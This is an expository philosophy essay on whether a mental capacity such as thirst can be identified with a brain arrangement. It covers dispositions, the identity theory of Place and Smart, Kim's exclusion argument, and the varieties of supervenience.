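# Can a Psychological Capacity Be Identified with a Material Arrangement? Identity, Supervenience and Multiple Realisability

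## The question and the terms it needs

Thirst is the desire that moves an animal to look for water and drink it. Grove and Knight (2024), in *The neurobiology of thirst and salt appetite*, trace its bodily basis to a few linked structures deep in the brain, where some cells respond directly when the blood becomes more concentrated. In people, a 1 to 3 per cent rise in concentration is enough to bring on thirst. Thirst also has a feel, familiar to anyone who has gone without water on a hot day.

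The desire and the brain activity occur together, but that doesn't settle how they are related. The desire for water may be the same thing as the activity in those structures, or it may be something distinct that the activity produces or merely accompanies. The same question arises for seeing, remembering and feeling pain, and its general form is the mind–body problem. Physicalists hold that everything is physical, including minds. Substance dualists hold that a person is a nonphysical thing, distinct from the human organism. Since the 1950s, though, much of the argument has been among philosophers who agree that thirst requires nothing more than a suitable body, but disagree about whether thirst is the same thing as some state of that body.

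### Capacity, exercise and basis

A drinking glass is an easier first case than a mind. The glass is fragile, meaning roughly that it would break if it fell on a hard floor. Its fragility is a capacity, something it is able to do or undergo. Its breaking, if it ever breaks, is the exercise of that capacity. The basis of the capacity is the glass's inner structure, that is, how its atoms are arranged and how firmly they hold together. This structure and the blow together cause the break. Philosophers more often call these three things a disposition, its manifestation and its causal basis. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dispositions* (2006) lists "capacity", "power" and "ability" among the near-equivalents of "disposition".

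A capacity can exist without being exercised. A glass that sits on a shelf for a century and is then melted down without ever breaking was fragile all along. In *The Material Mind*, Kistler treats cognitive abilities as dispositions of the same general kind as fragility. He warns against confusing a capacity with its exercise, using the example that every adult French citizen could become president of the republic, but this gives nobody the president's powers. On his view, an unexercised capacity is still real, so the glass is fragile while it sits on the shelf even though its breaking is only hypothetical.

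Naming a capacity also does not identify its basis. Molière mocked the learned man who says that opium puts people to sleep because it has a "dormitive virtue". This explanation names what opium can do but gives almost no information about why.

Philosophers disagree even about whether the fragility and the structure are two different things. David Armstrong identified a disposition with its basis. Elizabeth Prior, Robert Pargetter and Frank Jackson replied that fragility must be something further, because some things are fragile due to an irregular atomic structure and others due to weak bonds between molecules. On their view, fragility is the property of having some structure or other that makes a thing break easily. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry notes that these positions mirror those on mind and body. So at least part of the puzzle about thirst is not specific to minds.

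"Thirst" may mean the capacity to become thirsty or a particular bout of thirst. A woman who has just drunk a litre of water still has the capacity, but she is no longer thirsty. A bout is an exercise of the capacity, but while it lasts it also behaves like a capacity, because it is a readiness to do things, such as take a glass of water if someone held one out. The candidate for the material basis of the capacity is the standing wiring of the brain, and the candidate for the basis of the bout is the activity passing through that wiring at the time. Anyone who says that thirst is a state of the brain needs to say which they mean.

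The difference has divided identity theorists themselves. U. T. Place, one of the founders of the modern theory that experiences are brain processes, refused to extend it to beliefs and desires. He compared these to a car's horsepower, which is a fact about what the car would do. Armstrong took beliefs and desires to be brain states too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Mind/Brain Identity Theory* attributes their disagreement more to rival views of what dispositions are than to any dispute about the brain.

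### Parts and their arrangement

A material arrangement is a set of physical parts and the relations between them. These relations include distances, connections and the order in which the parts act on one another, so both a brain and a process in it count as arrangements.

The relations belong in the definition because the parts alone don't determine what a thing can do. In *Hylomorphism and Resurrection*, Jaworski (2013) imagines a man being put in a very strong bag and squashed with several tons of force, without anything leaking out. Before the squashing, the contents of the bag could think, feel and act. Afterwards the bag holds exactly the same materials, but they can't do any of these things because their organisation has changed.

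Almost everyone can accept this much. Physicalists accept it, since nobody thinks a machine is just a heap of its components. Jaworski points out that a substance dualist could also accept that structure makes a human organism what it is, and add that the person is something else. Jaworski also makes the stronger claim that structure is a basic feature of the world which physics by itself does not capture, but that claim needs further argument. The squashing example also implies nothing about the reverse case, in which the arrangement stays the same and the materials change.

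### Types and tokens, necessary and contingent truths

Liebesman's *Types and Tokens* begins with a note to a daughter: "Remember: homework, homework, homework!" The note contains two words if we count kinds of word, called types, and four if we count separate inscriptions, called tokens. Mental states can be counted in the same two ways. A nurse who says that pain is common after surgery is talking about the type, because no single patient's pain on a single afternoon is common.

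"Thirst is a brain state" can mean either of two things. Type identity is the claim that thirst in general is identical to some general kind of brain state. Token identity is the claim that each bout of thirst is identical to some particular brain event, which allows my bout and a goat's to be brain events of quite different kinds. A philosopher can accept token identity and reject type identity, and many do. Block (2007), in *What Is Functionalism?*, locates much of the dispute at the level of types, since people who agree that every particular pain is a physical event may still disagree about what all pains have in common that makes them pains.

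Types can also be broader or narrower. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the identity theory suggests that a believer in the theory would expect the brain process in his toothache today to be very similar to yesterday's, quite similar to his wife's and somewhat similar to his cat's, but would not be confident about an extraterrestrial's. Human toothache is an intermediate type, broader than a single toothache but narrower than toothache in every possible creature.

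The other distinction is between contingent and necessary truths. Suppose there are three cups on the table and two on the shelf. It is a contingent truth that there are three on the table, since there might have been more or fewer. But three cups and two cups would make five however things had been, so that truth is necessary. Philosophers often put this in terms of possible worlds, meaning complete ways things could have been, with the actual world as one of them. A necessary truth holds in all of them. There is also a weaker kind of necessity, which depends on the laws of nature. If I let go of a cup, it must fall given those laws, but a world with other laws involves no contradiction.

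Saul Kripke argued that whether a truth is necessary is a separate question from how people come to know it. The identity theorists of the 1950s had classed "sensations are brain processes" as contingent because it had to be discovered. Aristotle, for example, thought that the brain was for cooling the blood. Kripke replied that some discoveries are of necessary truths. It took research to find out that heat is the motion of molecules, but if that is what heat is, then there is no possible world in which heat is something else. If Kripke is right and thirst is a certain kind of brain state, then neither could occur without the other, and a single possible case of one without the other would refute the identity.

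### Four ways in which thirst and the brain might be linked

The candidates differ in how much they claim.

| Link | What it claims about thirst and its basis in the brain |
|---|---|
| Correlation | The two regularly occur together. |
| Causation | One brings the other about. |
| Supervenience | There can be no difference in thirst without some physical difference. |
| Identity | There is only one thing, which people describe in two ways. |

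Nobody disputes the correlation, and it is also what we observe most directly. A brain recording made alongside a report of thirst would look the same whichever of the stronger links held.

Nothing causes itself, so the brain activity cannot both cause the thirst and be identical with it. If they are identical, there is only one thing, and whatever is true of it is true under either description. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the identity theory gives the example of a professor of anatomy who is also dean of the medical school. If the professor hiccups in lectures, so does the dean, even if a visitor knows only that the professor does. Likewise, if a bout of thirst is a process in the middle of the head, then the thirst is in the middle of the head, even if it does not seem to be there.

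Identity entails supervenience, since a thing cannot differ from itself, but the converse does not hold. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience and Mind* explains that establishing that the mental supervenes on the physical leaves open whether the dependence is causal, or a matter of what mental words mean, of what the mental consists in, or of identity. Some philosophers add a further relation, grounding, on which a person is thirsty in virtue of certain physical facts. Unlike correlation, grounding runs in only one direction, from the physical facts to the thirst.

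### Which arrangement, and why that one

Explaining how thirst depends on the brain can mean answering either of two questions. One is which arrangement goes with which capacity. Researchers investigate this in the laboratory by stimulating or silencing a structure and seeing whether the animal drinks. A complete answer would be something like a very long table matching capacities to arrangements.

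The other question is why the table has the entries it does. Why does activity in these cells go with a desire for water, when it might have gone with hunger or with no desire at all? Adding more entries won't answer this, because the entries are what need explaining.

How philosophers explain the pairing of thirst with a brain state depends on how they think the two are linked. An identity theorist says they go together because they are the same thing, and nobody needs to explain why a thing accompanies itself. A philosopher who takes the link to be causal will cite laws that connect brain states with mental states, and then faces the question of why those laws hold. Some writers stop at the laws. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy quotes Jaegwon Kim on the emergentists, who thought mental properties were new features that appear when matter reaches a certain complexity, and some of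 whom held that we must accept the connection "with natural piety". On that view the pairing is brute, meaning it has no further explanation. Philosophers dispute whether the identity theorist's answer improves on this or only moves the difficulty to why anyone should believe in the identity.

### What thirst does and what it is like

We can describe a psychological state by what it does, which includes what causes it, what it causes, and how it combines with other states. Lack of water causes thirst, thirst makes an animal look for water, and drinking ends it. In a creature with beliefs, thirst acts together with those beliefs. In Block's parallel example, a person who wants an ice-cream cone will reach for the one on offer only if she takes it to be ice cream and not, say, a tube of axle grease.

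Thirst also has a phenomenal character, which is what being thirsty is like for the person or animal that is thirsty. The comparison with the glass is less helpful here. We can see in outline how to explain fragility fully, by following the blow through the glass's structure until the glass breaks. We could follow the signal from the blood to the brain cells and on to the search for water in much the same way. But someone who had followed every step might still ask why being in that condition feels like this, or feels like anything. Philosophers disagree about whether this is a good question. It is different from the question of how the animal comes to drink, and explaining the drinking does not obviously answer it.

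People sometimes seem to perform a task without consciously experiencing it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on the identity theory describes a cyclist on a familiar route who suddenly realises that he has crossed a bridge, followed a twisty path for half a mile and avoided the oncoming traffic, and remembers none of it. In one sense he perceived the road the whole way, or he would have hit something, but in another sense he was not conscious of it. The case is only suggestive, because he may have had the experiences and failed to store them, and the entry raises the question of whether anyone is ever wholly on automatic pilot.

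Mental states also differ in how much their effects matter compared with how they feel. A belief that the shop shuts at six matters mostly for what it leads someone to do, and it may have no particular feel. Someone who complains of toothache is complaining mostly about how it feels. An account of the mind in terms of what states do could therefore be right about the belief and still leave out something essential about the toothache. Thirst lies somewhere between them. A theory might explain completely why a thirsty woman goes to the tap, and we could still reasonably ask whether it had explained the dryness she feels.

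## How a mental state comes to be identified with a brain state

Thirst and a certain kind of brain activity occur together, and in 1933 the psychologist E. G. Boring thought this was enough to make them the same thing. He argued that two events that always happen at the same time and in the same place are a single event, so a perfect correlation is an identity. According to *Identity Theories*, a later survey, neither psychologists nor philosophers paid him much attention. One difficulty with his view was that he seems to have thought of greenness and warmth as qualities of experiences themselves. If experiences are brain events, some brain events would then be literally green or warm.

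The idea became respectable through three papers: Place's *Is Consciousness a Brain Process?* (1956), Herbert Feigl's *The "Mental" and the "Physical"* (1958, reissued in 1967) and J. J. C. Smart's *Sensations and Brain Processes* (1959). Place worked out his version in discussions with Smart at the University of Adelaide, though Smart accepted it only in 1957. Feigl reached his independently. All three philosophers confined the claim to conscious experience.

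### Lightning and the tides

Boring's rule is too permissive, because many things are correlated without being the same. Place gave the example of the tides, which vary with the phases of the moon. We say that the two are causally connected, not that a record of high water is a record of the moon. Flashes of lightning are also correlated with motions of electric charge through the air, but in that case we conclude that they are the same thing.

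On Place's rule, we treat two sets of observations as observations of the same event when the scientific account directly explains what the ordinary observer observes. Electric charges moving through the atmosphere produce the visual stimulation that leads an onlooker to report a flash of lightning, so the physics directly explains the report. The moon's position explains the height of the tide, but it explains what someone measuring the tide writes down only indirectly, through that height. We therefore don't treat observations of the moon and of the tide as observations of the same event.

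To identify a sensation, such as a certain kind of pain, with a brain process, a physiologist first finds that people report the pain whenever that process is going on in their brains. She then tries to explain why they describe the pain as they do, using that process and what else she knows about the nervous system. If she succeeds, she concludes that the pain is that process.

She needs the theory because introspection will never reveal a nerve impulse. A cloud looks like a white, fleecy mass from the ground, but a climber who walks up into it finds a mist of droplets, so he can follow the same thing from the distant view to the close one. Nobody can follow a pain to a synapse in this way. Place preferred lightning as the comparison because nobody sees electric charges by looking closely at lightning, either.

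A weakness of the procedure is that it does not rule out epiphenomenalism, the view held by some dualists that sensations are side effects of brain activity and affect nothing themselves. Epiphenomenalists can accept the physiologist's whole explanation of why people say what they say about pain, and still deny that the pain is the brain process.

### One thing under two descriptions

The words "pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning. People could describe their pains before anyone knew what the brain did, and Place agreed that there is no contradiction in saying that someone is in pain while nothing is happening in his brain. Many philosophers had concluded from such facts that pain could not be a brain process.

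Place replied that his critics had confused two uses of "is". "A square is an equilateral rectangle" is true by definition, but someone has to look at the table to find out whether "His table is an old packing case" is true. If it is true, the table is nothing more than a packing case. If sensations are brain processes, they are brain processes in the same sense that the table is a packing case.

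Smart made the same point with the planet Venus. He imagined a nation of late risers who often see the Evening Star but have never been up early enough to see the Morning Star. They talk about the same planet as the early risers do, without knowing it. Likewise, someone who can imagine being turned to stone and still feeling pain has shown only that "pain" and "brain process" differ in meaning, since he can equally well imagine that lightning isn't electrical. (Saul Kripke later argued that the two cases are not alike.)

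Place and Smart differed about how to state the relation. Smart said that a sensation is strictly identical with a brain process, while Place said that it is composed of one. Composition runs only one way, since a table is composed of its planks but the planks are not composed of the table. *Identity Theories* suggests that the difference mostly disappears once we specify how the parts fit together. A table is planks arranged in the right way, not just a pile of them. Likewise, a sensation could be identical with a material arrangement in the brain without being identical with a heap of neurons.

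### What a report of an after-image leaves open

Someone who looks away from a bright light may see an orange patch that isn't on the wall. Nothing in her brain is orange either, so the patch can seem to be a nonphysical thing. Place called this reasoning the phenomenological fallacy, the mistake of supposing that when she describes how things look to her, she is describing objects on a sort of cinema screen inside her head. Smart added that he was identifying the experience of having an after-image with a brain process, not the after-image itself. That experience is no more orange than the experience of seeing a tree is green.

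Smart thought the objection that worried him most came from the philosopher Max Black. We can discover that the Morning Star is the Evening Star because we pick out the planet in two ways, by its appearance in the morning and by its appearance in the evening. Someone who knows nothing about brains must also pick out her sensation by some property, and the obvious candidate is how it feels. If this property isn't physical, her sensation may still be a brain process, but it would have a nonphysical property, which implies dualism about properties instead of things.

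Smart answered that a report of an after-image is topic-neutral, meaning that it leaves open whether the thing reported is physical. Someone who says she has an orange after-image is saying roughly that something is going on that is like what goes on when she is awake, has her eyes open and has an orange in front of her in good light. A physicalist and a dualist could both say this. Smart compared it with saying that someone is in the room when that person is the doctor. The speaker may never have heard of doctors, but the "someone" and the doctor are still the same person.

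As Thomas Polger points out in *Are Sensations Still Brain Processes?*, it matters that Smart was describing what people already mean when they talk about sensations. Showing that we could describe sensations in neutral words would not be enough, because even if there were nonphysical orange qualities, we could refer to them neutrally as whatever typically occurs when someone sees an orange. Smart needed the stronger claim that ordinary talk of sensations does not commit speakers to anything nonphysical.

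Smart's answer relies on our being able to notice that two things are alike without being able to say in what respect, and he admitted that he wasn't sure we can. David Chalmers objected to the phrase "something is going on". If it covers everything that goes on in a person, it is too broad, and if it covers only experiences, the account uses the notion it was supposed to do without. Smart replied in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy by stressing what typically goes on. This rules out the heartbeat, because a person's heart beats all the time, not only when she sees an orange or has the after-image. The reply is less effective against someone who insists that the likeness she noticed was in how the two experiences felt.

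### Why not two things that always go together?

If all these replies succeed, they show that sensations could be brain processes. But a dualist can accept every correlation that researchers find between sensations and brain processes and still hold that the two are distinct.

No further observation would settle whether a mental state is identical with a brain state or only occurs alongside it. Feigl imagined an instrument, the autocerebroscope, that would let a man watch a magnified picture of the currents in his own brain. As his anger grew, he would see the pattern on the screen grow with it. Feigl thought this would be the most direct evidence anyone could have, but he conceded that it would fit two matching series of events, one mental and one physical, just as well as a single series. In his view, the step from matching to identity is a matter of philosophical interpretation.

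Smart thought Place was only partly right to call the identity theory a scientific hypothesis. Experiments can show that sensations are correlated with processes in the brain and not in the liver or kidneys. But no conceivable experiment could decide between the theory and epiphenomenalism, so Smart appealed to simplicity.

The dualist needs extra laws of nature, linking kinds of brain process to kinds of sensation. Feigl called what the dualist adds "nomological danglers" ("nomological" means relating to laws). The laws of physics and chemistry form a connected network, in which we can explain some laws by others. A law that a certain brain process brings a feeling of dryness would dangle from this network, since nothing in the network would explain it. Smart also thought such laws would be unlike any others we know of. He expected basic laws to relate simple things, such as particles, whereas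 these would relate a sensation to a configuration of perhaps billions of neurons.

He compared the dualist with Philip Gosse, a nineteenth-century naturalist who held that God created the earth in about 4000 BC complete with fossils and eroded cliffs. No evidence can refute Gosse, because he expects to find exactly what the geologists expect. But he has to accept without explanation millions of facts about the rocks that the geologists can explain.

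The comparison with Gosse is a little unfair to the dualist. Gosse gives up explanations that geologists already have, but the dualist doesn't give up an explanation of why certain brain processes feel as they do, because nobody had one. A dualist might also hope to find a few general laws rather than a separate law for each sensation. And simplicity only decides between theories that are otherwise equally good. Smart acknowledged this when he made his conclusion depend on there being no strong philosophical argument for dualism. He also described his opening case against danglers as largely a confession of faith.

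### Whether correlations can support the identity

Christopher Hill and Brian McLaughlin later revived Smart's reasoning as an inference to the best explanation. *Identités psychophysiques et inférence à la meilleure explication* (Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig, 2013) gives its starting point as the claim that for every type of conscious state Q there is a type of neural state N such that any organism is in Q if and only if it is in N. If Q and N are identical, we should expect this correlation. The dualist can explain it too, but only with more basic laws and with two kinds of property instead of one.

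Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig say that nobody disputes this starting point. But it is a strong claim, because it covers every organism, and Hilary Putnam objected to the identity theory on the grounds that quite different kinds of brain might produce the same pain. Even if we grant the correlations, it isn't obvious that an identity can explain them.

Jaegwon Kim argued that mind–brain identities explain nothing themselves and are only rules for redescribing what we have already explained. An identity between a person's two names works in the same way. The French comics artist Jean Giraud also signed his work "Moebius". Suppose that geneticists have explained why Giraud is 1.75 metres tall, and we then learn that Giraud is Moebius. We can now explain Moebius's height, but the explanation comes entirely from genetics. The identity only lets us restate it with another name.

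Jared Bates replies that correlations are a special case. He argues that the premise that Q is N entails by itself that whatever is in Q is in N, and vice versa. Since there is no earlier explanation for the identity to pass along, he concludes, the identity itself must explain the correlation. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig answer that if Q is N, the correlation is merely the fact that whatever is in N is in N, which needs no explanation, so there was none to pass along.

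They turn this into a dilemma for anyone who rests the identity on the correlations. Defenders often say that an identity needs no explanation, because it makes no sense to ask why a thing is itself. But by the same reasoning the correlation needs no explanation either, so nobody can argue for the identity by saying that it explains the correlation. If the correlation does need an explanation, so does the identity, and since these defenders admit that they have none to give, the identity is as brute as the dualist's laws.

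The charge of triviality seems to me less damaging than its proponents suggest. Someone who notices that Giraud and Moebius are always in the same city has good reason to suspect that they are one man, even though the coincidence will no longer need explaining once he knows that they are. So a correlation can be evidence for an identity that makes it trivial. But the example has no rival hypothesis like dualism. If Giraud and Moebius were two men who travelled together, somebody could find them both in one room. We have no comparable way to check whether a sensation and a brain state are two things, so the case for identity still depends on how much simplicity should count in its favour.

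### The causal argument

A better argument starts from what mental states do. Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig take their version from David Papineau:

1. Every physical effect has a sufficient physical cause.
2. Mental states have physical effects.
3. These effects are not systematically caused twice over.
4. So mental states are physical states.

When the thirsty woman reaches for a glass, the movement of her arm is a physical event. By the first premise, some physical event is enough to cause it, presumably activity in her brain that sends signals to the muscles. By the second premise, her thirst also causes it. If her thirst were not a physical cause, the movement would have two separate causes, each sufficient without the other. The third premise rules that out, so her thirst must be among the physical causes.

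A dualist has to reject one of the premises. He can deny the first and say that minds sometimes move matter. The evidence for that premise is inductive, since physiologists have traced many bodily movements to physical causes without having to posit a mental force. He can deny the second, as the epiphenomenalist does, but then nobody has ever taken a drink because she felt thirsty, or complained of toothache because her tooth hurt. Or he can deny the third. Effects do occasionally have two sufficient causes, as when two members of a firing squad hit the heart at the same moment, but it would be extraordinary if this happened every time anyone acted.

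This argument avoids the dilemma about correlations. Even if the identity needs no explanation, it is not trivial that thirst makes people's arms move, so the identity still has something to explain. Here the dualist's explanation is worse, because he must reject one of three plausible premises. David Lewis had given a causal argument for the identity in 1966, though he started from the claim that an experience is defined by its causal role.

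Drapeau Vieira Contim and Ludwig think that Papineau is committed to something like Lewis's claim, even though he holds that when we think about pain we think about how it feels, and not about its causes and effects. His argument requires us to know what pain typically causes, and anyone who knows that can describe pain as the state with those effects. Their objection doesn't seem decisive, because most people know that thunder frightens dogs, but frightening dogs isn't part of what "thunder" means.

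The argument concerns particular events, so it shows at most that this woman's thirst this afternoon was a physical event, which is a claim of token identity. To reach the claim that thirst in general is a kind of brain state, we have to ask which of the event's properties made her arm move.

### Kim's exclusion argument

Many of Jaegwon Kim's fellow physicalists held that being thirsty supervenes on the state of the brain but is not identical with any brain state. In his 1998 book *Mind in a Physical World*, Kim argued that this position leaves thirst with no causal role.

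The woman was in brain state B when she reached for the glass. On the view that Kim was attacking, B guaranteed that she was thirsty, but being thirsty is a distinct property from being in B. B was sufficient to move her arm. If her thirst also moved it, then the movement had two sufficient causes, and the same would be true of every other action. If we refuse to accept that, B excludes her thirst as a cause, so thirst was not why she reached for the glass.

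The same problem arises for thirst's effects inside the mind, such as causing her to decide to get up. The decision also supervenes on a brain state, which we can call C. Once C occurs she has decided, whatever came before. So thirst can bring about the decision only by bringing about C, and C is a physical state with a sufficient physical cause of its own. Kim concluded that a physicalist must either identify thirst with a physical state or accept, like the epiphenomenalist, that it causes nothing.

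Non-reductive physicalists, who accept supervenience and reject identity, usually reply that causes at different levels don't compete. Stephen Yablo's example is a pigeon that has been trained to peck at anything red and pecks at a scarlet triangle. The triangle's being scarlet was enough to make the pigeon peck, but it would be odd to conclude that its being red was irrelevant, since being scarlet is one way of being red. Similarly, if being in B is one way of being thirsty, then B can't occur without the thirst, and the two are not independent causes of the same effect.

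These philosophers add that Kim's reasoning would also deny causal power to ordinary physical properties. A hurricane's wind speed supervenes on the motions of air molecules, so by the same reasoning the wind speed would have no power to knock down a house. Kim replied that a large object can do things that none of its parts can do, so the properties of the parts don't make the object's own properties causally redundant. Thirst and B, however, belong to the same woman at the same time, so B could still make thirst redundant.

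I find the pigeon example more persuasive than the hurricane example, but it helps the non-reductive physicalist only if B guarantees thirst as strictly as scarlet guarantees red. A dualist also thinks that B always brings thirst, by a dangling law, but nobody would conclude from this that B is a way of being thirsty. So the non-reductive physicalist needs to explain what makes the guarantee stronger than a law of nature. If he can, he may accept all three premises of the causal argument, provided that an effect doesn't count as caused twice over when one of its causes is a way of being the other. The argument would then still count against dualism, but it would no longer favour identity over non-reductive physicalism.

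### What the theory's present defenders keep

Polger, writing fifty years after Smart, keeps nearly all of the original theory. He agrees that people who report sensations are reporting something, that what they report is strictly identical with a brain process, and that this is a claim about what sensations are, not about what words mean. He also accepts that the theory has to be preferred to dualism on its general merits, because it makes no predictions that dualists would dispute. He leaves open whether simplicity is the greatest of those merits. Hill and McLaughlin rely more heavily on simplicity. McLaughlin has also defended the explanatory power of identities against Kim, arguing that whether one fact explains another can depend on how we describe them.

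The identity theory, as Polger understands it, is compatible with members of very different species sharing some sensations, and with one person's brain reorganising itself after an injury. He identifies sensations with brain processes, not with the molecular events inside them, and a single kind of brain process may vary a good deal in its molecular details.

The largest change is that defenders now follow Kripke in taking the identity to be necessary, whereas Smart called it contingent. This makes Black's objection easier to answer, because Polger sees no reason to accept that we must pick out a sensation by a property that settles, as a matter of meaning, what counts as a sensation. He can therefore keep Smart's topic-neutral reports without depending on them. But if sensations are necessarily brain processes, nonphysical sensations are impossible, and Polger accepts this. Smart, by contrast,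 thought dualism was perfectly intelligible and objected only that it was much less simple than his own view.

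## What supervenience says and what it leaves unexplained

Non-reductive physicalists need the state of the brain to guarantee thirst, and they usually express this guarantee as supervenience. Kim (1982), in *Psychophysical Supervenience*, introduced the idea by asking whether an atom-for-atom copy of you would share your likes and dislikes and feel pain as you do. If you think the copy would have to, you believe that the mental supervenes on the physical.

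Some properties of a thing do not supervene on its physical make-up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supervenience* (2005) describes a forger who copies an El Greco down to the last particle of pigment. The copy must have the same arrangement of colours as the original, so that arrangement supervenes on the microscopic physical properties of the canvas. The price does not supervene on them, because the copy will fetch much less at auction.

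### From ethics to the philosophy of mind

The idea of supervenience came from ethics. If St Francis was a good man, anyone exactly like him in character and conduct must be good too. G. E. Moore wrote in 1922 that two things "cannot differ in quality without differing in intrinsic nature", though he didn't use the word "supervenience". R. M. Hare used it in 1952 for the relation between moral and natural properties, and later recalled that people in Oxford were already using it that way in the 1940s. Both held that a thing's goodness depends on its natural properties without being one of them or a combination of them.

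Donald Davidson brought the idea into the philosophy of mind in 1970. He believed that every mental event is a physical event, but that no strict laws connect mental kinds with physical kinds. He used supervenience to say that mental characteristics still depend on physical ones.

Supervenience also suited physicalists who had given up type identity because creatures with very different bodies might all feel pain. It rules out different mental states in physically identical creatures but allows the same mental state in physically different ones. Kim (2002), in *El problema mente-cuerpo tras cincuenta años*, recalls that supervenience seemed to offer a way to put the physical first without reducing the mental to it.

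### Weak, strong and global supervenience

"No mental difference without a physical difference" can mean several things, depending on what we compare. Weak supervenience compares creatures within a single possible world. If the mental weakly supervenes on the physical, no world contains two creatures that are physically alike but mentally different. But weak supervenience allows another world in which a creature physically just like you feels nothing.

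Strong supervenience rules this out, because it compares creatures across worlds as well. For every mental property M, it claims:

□∀x [Mx → ∃P (Px ∧ □∀y (Py → My))]

The formula means that, necessarily, anything that has M has some physical property P such that, necessarily, anything that has P has M. If M is thirst, the claim is that a thirsty woman is in some physical condition, possibly an extremely complicated one, that nothing could be in without being thirsty. Each box stands for "necessarily". The first applies the claim to every possible world, and the second extends the link between P and M from the woman's own world to all the others. Without the second box, the formula expresses weak supervenience.

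Davidson later said that he had meant only weak supervenience, which allows that you could have had a different mental life with no physical difference. But if that is possible, your mental life depends on more than your physical condition, which physicalists want to deny. It is also hard to see why physical duplicates in different worlds could differ mentally if duplicates in the same world never could.

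Global supervenience claims that any two worlds alike in every physical respect are also alike in every mental respect. This accommodates mental states that depend on a creature's surroundings or history. In Kim's example, he is thinking of Vienna, a city he has visited. A replica just made in a laboratory could be in the same brain state, with the same image of an old church, but it has never had any connection with Vienna, so it isn't thinking of Vienna. Nor can it see a tree if there is no tree in front of it. Kim responded by limiting his own thesis to internal psychological states, which don't involve anything outside the creature or any time other than the present. A defender of global supervenience doesn't need this limit, because a creature's surroundings and history are part of its world.

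Global supervenience is weak because it places no constraint on the minds in two worlds that differ physically in any way, however remote the difference. Kim later imagined a world just like ours except for one extra ammonia molecule in a ring of Saturn. That world isn't a physical duplicate of ours, so global supervenience allows that nobody in it has a mind. Strong supervenience avoids this result, because the people in that world are still physical duplicates of us. But the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that a similar problem arises within the body. If two women are physically identical except that one has an extra electron in a toenail, they aren't duplicates, and strong supervenience allows any mental difference between them.

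One repair, also Kim's, is to count only the minimal physical condition that suffices for a given mental state, which presumably leaves out toenails. But then someone has to find out what that condition is, which is McGinn's main complaint in *Again, Supervenience*. He thinks we need a theory of which aspects of the brain matter, and that such a theory would make the bare claim of supervenience unnecessary.

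Most physicalists think that physicalism is true of our world but might have been false. They allow that there could have been a world with everything physical that ours contains, plus immaterial spirits that never interfere with anything. Such a world would be a physical duplicate of ours that differed mentally, so its mere possibility would refute a global supervenience claim about all worlds. Frank Jackson avoids this problem by considering only the worlds we would get by copying everything physical in our world and then stopping. On his account, physicalism is the claim that any such world would be a copy of ours in every respect.

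Finally, "cannot" may mean "cannot, given the laws of nature" or "cannot, whatever the laws are". In metals, a law connects electrical conductivity with thermal conductivity, so two metals can't differ in one without differing in the other. But the law might have been different. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that nearly everyone, including dualists who follow Descartes, accepts that the laws of nature make the mental supervene on the physical in some way. The dispute is whether the link is any stronger than a law of nature.

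### Four arrangements and three capacities

Suppose there are only four material arrangements and three capacities: to feel thirst, hunger or an itch. Every creature has exactly one arrangement and exactly one capacity. If capacity supervenes on arrangement, then all creatures with the same arrangement have the same capacity. Each arrangement can be assigned any of the three capacities, so there are 3⁴ = 81 possible assignments. Here are three of them.

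| Arrangement | Assignment A | Assignment B | Assignment C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | thirst | hunger | thirst |
| 2 | thirst | itch | thirst |
| 3 | hunger | thirst | thirst |
| 4 | itch | thirst | thirst |

All 81 assignments satisfy supervenience, which excludes only patterns where creatures with the same arrangement differ in capacity. Without supervenience, some creatures with arrangement 1 might feel thirst while others felt hunger. Each arrangement could go with any one of the three capacities, any two, or all three. That makes seven possibilities per arrangement and 7⁴ = 2,401 possible patterns overall. Someone who learns that capacity supervenes on arrangement can rule out all but 81 of these, but she still doesn't know which of the 81 is the actual one, or why.

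She could find out which by examining one creature of each arrangement. If the creature with arrangement 3 feels hunger, supervenience implies that every other creature with arrangement 3 does too. After four examinations she could fill in the whole column, but she still couldn't explain the entries.

Strong supervenience doesn't help her with this. If capacity supervenes only weakly on arrangement, each possible world has one of the 81 assignments, but which one may vary from world to world. If capacity supervenes strongly, every world has the same assignment. So if assignment A is the actual one, arrangement 3 must bring hunger. But knowing that it must doesn't explain why it does. Similarly, a teacher who says only that there couldn't be a largest prime number hasn't explained why there isn't one.

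Assignment C shows that supervenience doesn't require the arrangement to make a difference. Every creature feels thirst whatever its arrangement, so no two creatures differ in capacity, and trivially no two differ in capacity without differing in arrangement. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives a more extreme example. Nothing can be both a kangaroo and not a kangaroo, so no two things differ in that respect, and the property of being both supervenes on being dusty, although it doesn't depend on dust at all. So we can't infer from supervenience that a creature has its capacity in virtue of its arrangement. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science's *Supervenience*, doubts about whether supervenience captures dependence grew in the early 2000s, and philosophers are now more likely to appeal to grounding.

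### What rival theories have in common

Kim later came to think that supervenience was not a theory of mind and body, mainly because philosophers who disagree about almost everything else can all accept it.

Believers in type identity must accept it, since identity entails supervenience. Functionalists, who define pain by its typical causes and effects, also accept it so long as they think that only physical states play the role. Two creatures with the same physical make-up, under the same physical laws, have internal states with the same causes and effects, so if one of them is in pain, the other is too. (If the laws were different, the same make-up might have different effects, so a functionalist needs to hold the laws fixed.)

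Epiphenomenalists think that the same brain activity always produces the same sensations as side effects, so if one creature is in pain and another isn't, they must differ physically. Emergentists likewise expect the same mental properties to appear under the same physical conditions. Even a substance dualist could accept supervenience, if he thought that souls and bodies are linked so that no soul ever changes without a change in its body.

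In ethics, as Kim points out, philosophers likewise agree on supervenience but explain it differently. Ethical naturalists think that St Francis's double must be good because "good" can be defined by natural features, such as being kind. Moore would have said that we simply grasp this as a basic truth. Hare thought it was a matter of consistency, because someone who commends one man but refuses to commend his exact double is misusing the language of commendation.

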